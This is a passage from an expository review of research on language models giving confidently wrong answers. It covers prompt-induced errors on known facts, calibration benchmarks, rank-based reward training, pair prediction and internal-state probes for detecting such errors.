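*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) isolated errors that models make despite being able to give the right answer. The study tested seven open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model first answered every question six times with three solved examples in the prompt, once by always choosing the most likely token and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. A question counted as known only if the model consistently gave the exact answer.

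This test is strict, but a model can pass it without being certain. The earlier model, which gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, samples the first answer 84% of the time at this temperature. If that answer was right, the model would pass in 43% of cases.

The models then answered the known questions again, this time after a different introduction and one solved example. In the "child" setting, the writer asks for help with a big school project. In the "Alice-Bob" setting, two students face a hard test, and the weaker one, Bob, answers the questions and only needs to pass. This prompt also contains deliberate spelling mistakes. If a model's most likely answer was now wrong, it counted as an error despite knowledge.

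Simhi and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of the first answer token, by its lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from errors, using equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the errors fell on the confident side of the threshold.

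Instruction tuning made the problem worse. In the child setting, about 20% of the base Mistral 7B model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

Some errors will lie above the best threshold whenever confidence separates right from wrong answers imperfectly. If confidence followed bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, having 10% of errors above the threshold would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.97, and 40% to about 0.64. We would therefore expect these shares from an ordinary, imperfect confidence score.

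The stronger evidence is that the same confident errors occur in both settings. The table gives the percentage of questions with a confident error in at least one setting that have one in both. The "random" columns give the same percentage for randomly chosen sets of errors of equal size.

| Model, TriviaQA | Token probability: random, confident | Semantic entropy: random, confident |
|---|---|---|
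| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6%, 27.4% | 2.7%, 16.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.1%, 28.2% | 3.9%, 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 7.3%, 19.4% | 4.0%, 15.8% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 8.0%, 36.5% | 7.3%, 19.1% |

Simhi and colleagues conclude that these errors are not noise, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose each setting produces 1,000 errors, 200 of them confident, and the two sets of errors overlap by 40%, in the middle of the reported range. If confidence were unrelated across settings, the confident errors would overlap by about 6%. If it carried over completely, they would overlap by 40%. Most of the measured values lie in between, so confidence depends partly on the question. This dependence is a simple explanation for why the overlap exceeds chance, and the overlap does not show that confident errors arise by a different mechanism from hesitant ones.

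### Do the prompts cause the errors?

Both prompts could produce errors that an ordinary user would never see. A base model continues text, so if the text describes Bob as a weak student who only needs to pass, the model may give a wrong answer because it is predicting what Bob would write. Such an error would not be a failure to use what the model has learned. The number of solved examples also fell from three to one, which could cause some errors regardless of the wording.

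*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) addressed the first concern with prompts that resemble ordinary requests. Some were requests for help, and others were instructions to be accurate and not to speculate. Human annotators judged a sample of these prompts to be neutral. The table gives the percentage of known questions that each model answered wrongly.

| Model | TriviaQA: realistic, Alice-Bob | Natural Questions: realistic, Alice-Bob |
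|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7%, 4.2% | 7.1%, 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2%, 6.2% | 10.6%, 13.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.9%, 6.4% | 9.2%, 12.3% |

Realistic prompts produced 12% to 26% fewer errors than the Alice-Bob prompt, so most of the errors do not depend on that setup. Errors still occurred when the prompt explicitly asked for correct information. Given one such prompt, Gemma called a solid with five flat faces a "pentagon", although it had previously answered "pentahedron".

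With the realistic prompts, 9% to 43% of the errors were again confident. For Mistral, measured by token probability, these confident errors occurred on roughly 1% of the questions it knew in TriviaQA and 4% in Natural Questions. The rate in everyday use is unknown because researchers wrote the prompts and still reduced the number of solved examples from three to one.

Some of these errors may also be correct answers in different words. When Simhi and colleagues checked 40 supposed errors by hand, one was essentially correct. That is only 2.5%, but a model is likely to be confident in such answers. If it were confident in all of them, and 10% of all supposed errors were confident, these answers would make up a quarter of the confident errors.

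### Sorting errors by knowledge and certainty

*HACK* classifies errors by whether the model has the right answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one.

| | Low certainty | High certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model lacks the answer | Informed hedging | Uninformed guess |
| Model has the answer | Hesitation | Certainty misalignment |

Learned misconceptions and confident inventions both fall under "uninformed guess". The scheme therefore does not separate false beliefs from missing facts, although the two may need different remedies.

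To check the knowledge axis, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it answers. They averaged the activations separately for right answers and for errors, then added a multiple of the difference to 48 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only where the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the other errors.

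This supports the classification, but the boundary is not sharp. Steering failed on most known questions, and its successes on the others suggest that a model can contain a fact and still fail six times in a row to state it.

Missing knowledge causes far more errors than lapses on questions the model knows. Mistral never gave the right answer to 7,650 of the TriviaQA questions, while the realistic prompts produced errors on about 765 of the questions it knew. On Natural Questions, the ratio was more than 20 to 1. Simhi and colleagues analysed confidence only for errors on known questions, so their results do not show which group contains the larger number of confident errors.

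### Switching off attention heads

In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (October 2026), Ren, Li and colleagues tried to trace confident errors to particular attention heads. They sorted answers to multiple-choice questions into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether its probability was at least 0.5. For each group, they attached to every head an adjustable gate that could reduce the head's output to zero, and trained the gates to reproduce the model's own answers. One round of training favoured closed gates and another favoured open ones. They counted a head as supporting that kind of answer if its gate stayed open in both rounds.

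The final method, CoCHI, combines the heads that support confident wrong answers with those that do not support confident right ones. It then switches off the six to eight highest-scoring heads for all questions. The table compares its ECE with that of a single fitted temperature.

| Model | MMLU: temperature, CoCHI | MedMCQA (medical exams): temperature, CoCHI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.066, 0.060 | 0.056, 0.038 |
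| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.057, 0.049 | 0.056, 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.090, 0.085 | 0.060, 0.038 |

The gains are under 0.01 on MMLU and about 0.02 on MedMCQA, and accuracy changed by less than three percentage points.

A further experiment undermines the causal explanation. When Ren and colleagues switched off only the heads that support confident wrong answers, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and ECE rose to 0.475. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads had nearly the same effect, with 21% accuracy. The model may just need these heads to answer at all.

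CoCHI also lowered ECE less for confident errors than for hesitant right answers. In a group that contains only wrong answers, ECE equals the average confidence. Ren and colleagues did not measure AUROC or the error rate among the most confident answers, so their results do not show whether the method makes confident errors easier to find.

### How current models stand

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to state the probability that their answers to six sets of questions were correct. The newest models, from 2025, included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, where accuracy was 58.6%, and underconfident on easier science and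 reading questions.

LifeEval is designed to vary only difficulty. A model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and estimates the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the correct age. US life tables provide the true probability.

| Allowed error | Average stated confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

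The true probability rises by 82 percentage points from the hardest version to the easiest, but stated confidence rises by only 46. Psychologists have found the same "hard-easy effect" in people. It appears whenever confidence changes too little with difficulty, so a model can be overconfident on one test and underconfident on another without any change in how it judges its answers.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better. Their stated confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94 on average, compared with 0.48 for the other models. On LifeEval their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others, although the two groups' guesses were almost equally good. But the uncertainty in LifeEval comes from human lifespans, and a model can work it out from known statistics, which is a different skill from noticing that a remembered fact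 is wrong.

Public benchmarks are more informative about the newest models' error rates than about their calibration. AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and does not penalise a model for declining to answer. The best models scored only slightly above zero when Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched the benchmark in November 2025.

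By late 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 67 and 79% of answers right. These figures imply that about 12% of its answers were wrong and that it declined or gave only a partial answer on the other 9%. In an Artificial Analysis ranking from before that release, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 with 67% right, which implies about 24% wrong, twice the share for Fable 5.2. However, when Fable 5.2 did not give the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more than half the time.

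The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in the earlier ranking, at 1%. Even a model that knows very little can achieve a low rate by declining to answer almost everything it does not know. None of these scores measures how confident the model was in each wrong answer.

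### Training a model to rank its answers

Selective prediction depends only on the order of the confidences, so a reward can target that order directly. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers instead of leaving to a person.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, propose such a reward, called RLSR. During training, the model answers a batch of questions several times and states a confidence each time. The method ranks all $n$ responses from least to most confident. A right answer at rank $r$ earns $w_r$ and a wrong one loses $w_r$, where

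$$w_r = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \frac{1}{n-j+1} \approx -\ln\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right).$$

The penalty for a wrong answer has the same form as the log loss, with the answer's rank in place of its probability. It is about 0.7 in the middle of the confidence ranking and 4.6 at one percent from the top, so the most confident errors receive by far the largest penalties.

However, the reward is not a proper score, because a right answer earns the same weight that a wrong answer loses. For an answer with chance $q$ of being right, the expected reward is $(2q-1)w_r$. If the other confidences stay fixed, the model does best by stating the highest possible confidence whenever $q$ is above one half. Across the batch, the total reward is still highest when the answers are ranked by $q$.

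Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require combining several facts. They compared RLSR with a plain 0/1 reward and with RLCR, whose reward includes a Brier term. The table gives accuracy on the most confident 10% and 50% of answers.

| Training | Similar questions: 10%, 50% | ECE | Other questions: 10%, 50% | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.0%, 37.8% | 0.57 | 59.1%, 54.9% | 0.40 |
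| 0/1 reward | 45.5%, 41.8% | 0.56 | 52.6%, 53.1% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 53.5%, 50.4% | 0.05 | 53.5%, 55.3% | 0.23 |
| RLSR | 66.0%, 57.2% | 0.24 | 62.0%, 59.5% | 0.28 |

At 50% coverage on similar questions, 42.8% of the answers RLSR kept were wrong, compared with 49.6% for RLCR. RLCR was much better calibrated, but its confidence scores were worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. On other kinds of questions, RLSR improved on the starting model by only three to five points.

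Higher accuracy does not fully explain the difference. On questions that all three trained models got right or all got wrong, RLSR's average stated confidence was 0.89 for right answers and 0.52 for wrong ones, compared with 0.45 and 0.39 for RLCR and 1.00 and 0.98 for the 0/1 reward.

Confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones on a medical test. The models got 57% to 59% of the questions right, and Luo and colleagues looked for a confidence threshold above which at least 75% of answers would be right. The model trained with the 0/1 reward reached at most 66.6%, and temperature scaling did not change this. RLSR reached 78.9%, but only by answering 3% of the 1,273 questions, which corresponds to 30 right answers out of 38. RLCR reached 72.2%, or 13 out of 18. These numbers are too small to establish which method is better. RLSR stated 100% confidence in all eight of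 its accepted wrong answers.

### Predicting pairs of answers

A low probability for a written answer can reflect uncertainty about the answer or about its wording. When asked for a distant digit of pi, a model may give the reply "That is 7" a probability of 0.1 because it splits its probability evenly among the ten digits, or because it puts all its probability on 7 and splits it evenly among ten ways of wording the reply.

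Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, separate these cases by training a model on two independent answers to each question. The model sees the first answer while it predicts the second. If it did not know the digit, the first answer is useful and its prediction changes. If it already knew, there is nothing to gain. Their confidence measure compares the probability of a reply $y$ before and after the model has seen that same reply:

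$$C(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid y \text{ seen})}.$$

If a model does not know the digit and has only one way to state it, its probability rises from 0.1 to 1 when the reply is added to its input, so $C$ is 0.1. If the model knows the digit, the probability stays at 0.1, so $C$ is 1.

The measure limits how often a calibrated model makes things up. Take all the inputs that the model cannot tell apart, and let $q$ be the true probability of reply $y$ for each one. The model's first prediction is the average $\mathbb{E}[q]$. After seeing $y$, its prediction is $\mathbb{E}[q^2]/\mathbb{E}[q]$, so

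$$C(y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[q]^2}{\mathbb{E}[q^2]} \le \Pr(q > 0),$$

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The chance that $y$ is a reply the source of the training answers would never give is therefore at most $1 - C(y)$.

Pairs of outcomes also reveal the grouping loss, which single outcomes can only bound from below. In the earlier example, half the answers were 95% likely to be right and half 45%, with an average of 0.7. If each question had two independent outcomes, seeing that the first was right would raise the prediction for the second from 0.7 to 0.789. Multiplying the increase by 0.7 gives 0.0625, which is the grouping loss. This calculation measures how much the hidden groups differ, but it does not identify which group an answer belongs to.

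In tests on ambiguous images labeled by many annotators, the best pair model predicted an average squared error of 0.054 in its own probabilities, and the actual error was 0.052. An ensemble of eight networks predicted 0.014, but its actual error was 0.053. Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model on statements about the first 3,000 digits of pi. Filtering its statements by $C$ left no more false ones than filtering by token probability or by agreement among samples. Malformed text sometimes produced values of $C$ above 10,000, which are impossible for a calibrated model.

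Pair prediction needs two independent answers per question, and most text supplies only one. It cannot flag a myth that the training answers repeat, because $q$ is then above zero. It can identify ignorance behind a low probability, but it adds little for errors whose token probability is already high. Since no probability exceeds 1, $C(y)$ is never lower than $p(y)$, so a wrong answer with a token probability of 0.95 always looks trustworthy.

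### Probes of internal states

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. It draws on information that the output probability lacks, as does Chen and colleagues' group-by-group recalibration.

Simhi and colleagues trained probes on activations from the fifteenth layer and measured what share of confident errors on known questions each detection method caught. Probes caught a larger share than methods based on sampling or entropy, and prompts that asked the model to reflect on its answer caught the smallest share. Raising the proportion of confident errors in the probe's training data to 65% increased detection further, and the resulting probe beat existing methods by 1% to 5%.

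The comparison puts confidence-based methods at a disadvantage because Simhi and colleagues selected the test errors for high confidence. A more informative result is that probes detected nearly as large a share of these errors as of errors in general. Probes also transferred between prompt styles with a loss of less than five percentage points. They transferred less well between models, since a probe trained on a dataset not specific to a model was worse at detecting that model's errors.

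Probes still miss some confident errors on known questions, and the experiments did not test probes on learned misconceptions. A probe cannot detect a falsehood that the network represents in the same way as a fact.

### A second model and retrieval

A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions that both had the knowledge to answer. Only 9% to 16% of all the errors either model made were shared by both. If both models make equally many errors, the second would also be wrong on 17% to 28% of the questions that the first gets wrong. Checking whether the two agree would expose at least 72% of the first model's errors.

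The same check would also reject right answers, because the second model does not know about 10% of the answers that the first one knows on TriviaQA and 22% on Natural Questions. *HACK* did not test such a detector, so these figures are estimates from the overlap in what the models know. They also apply only to lapses, since two models that learned the same misconception from similar text will agree on it.

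Retrieval, which searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, is the only one of these methods that can supply a fact no model has learned. It also lets users check the answer against the documents. But it fails when the search finds nothing relevant or the documents repeat the error. If models follow retrieved passages as readily as they followed the swapped reasoning in Yaldiz and colleagues' experiment, a wrong document will produce a wrong answer with high confidence.
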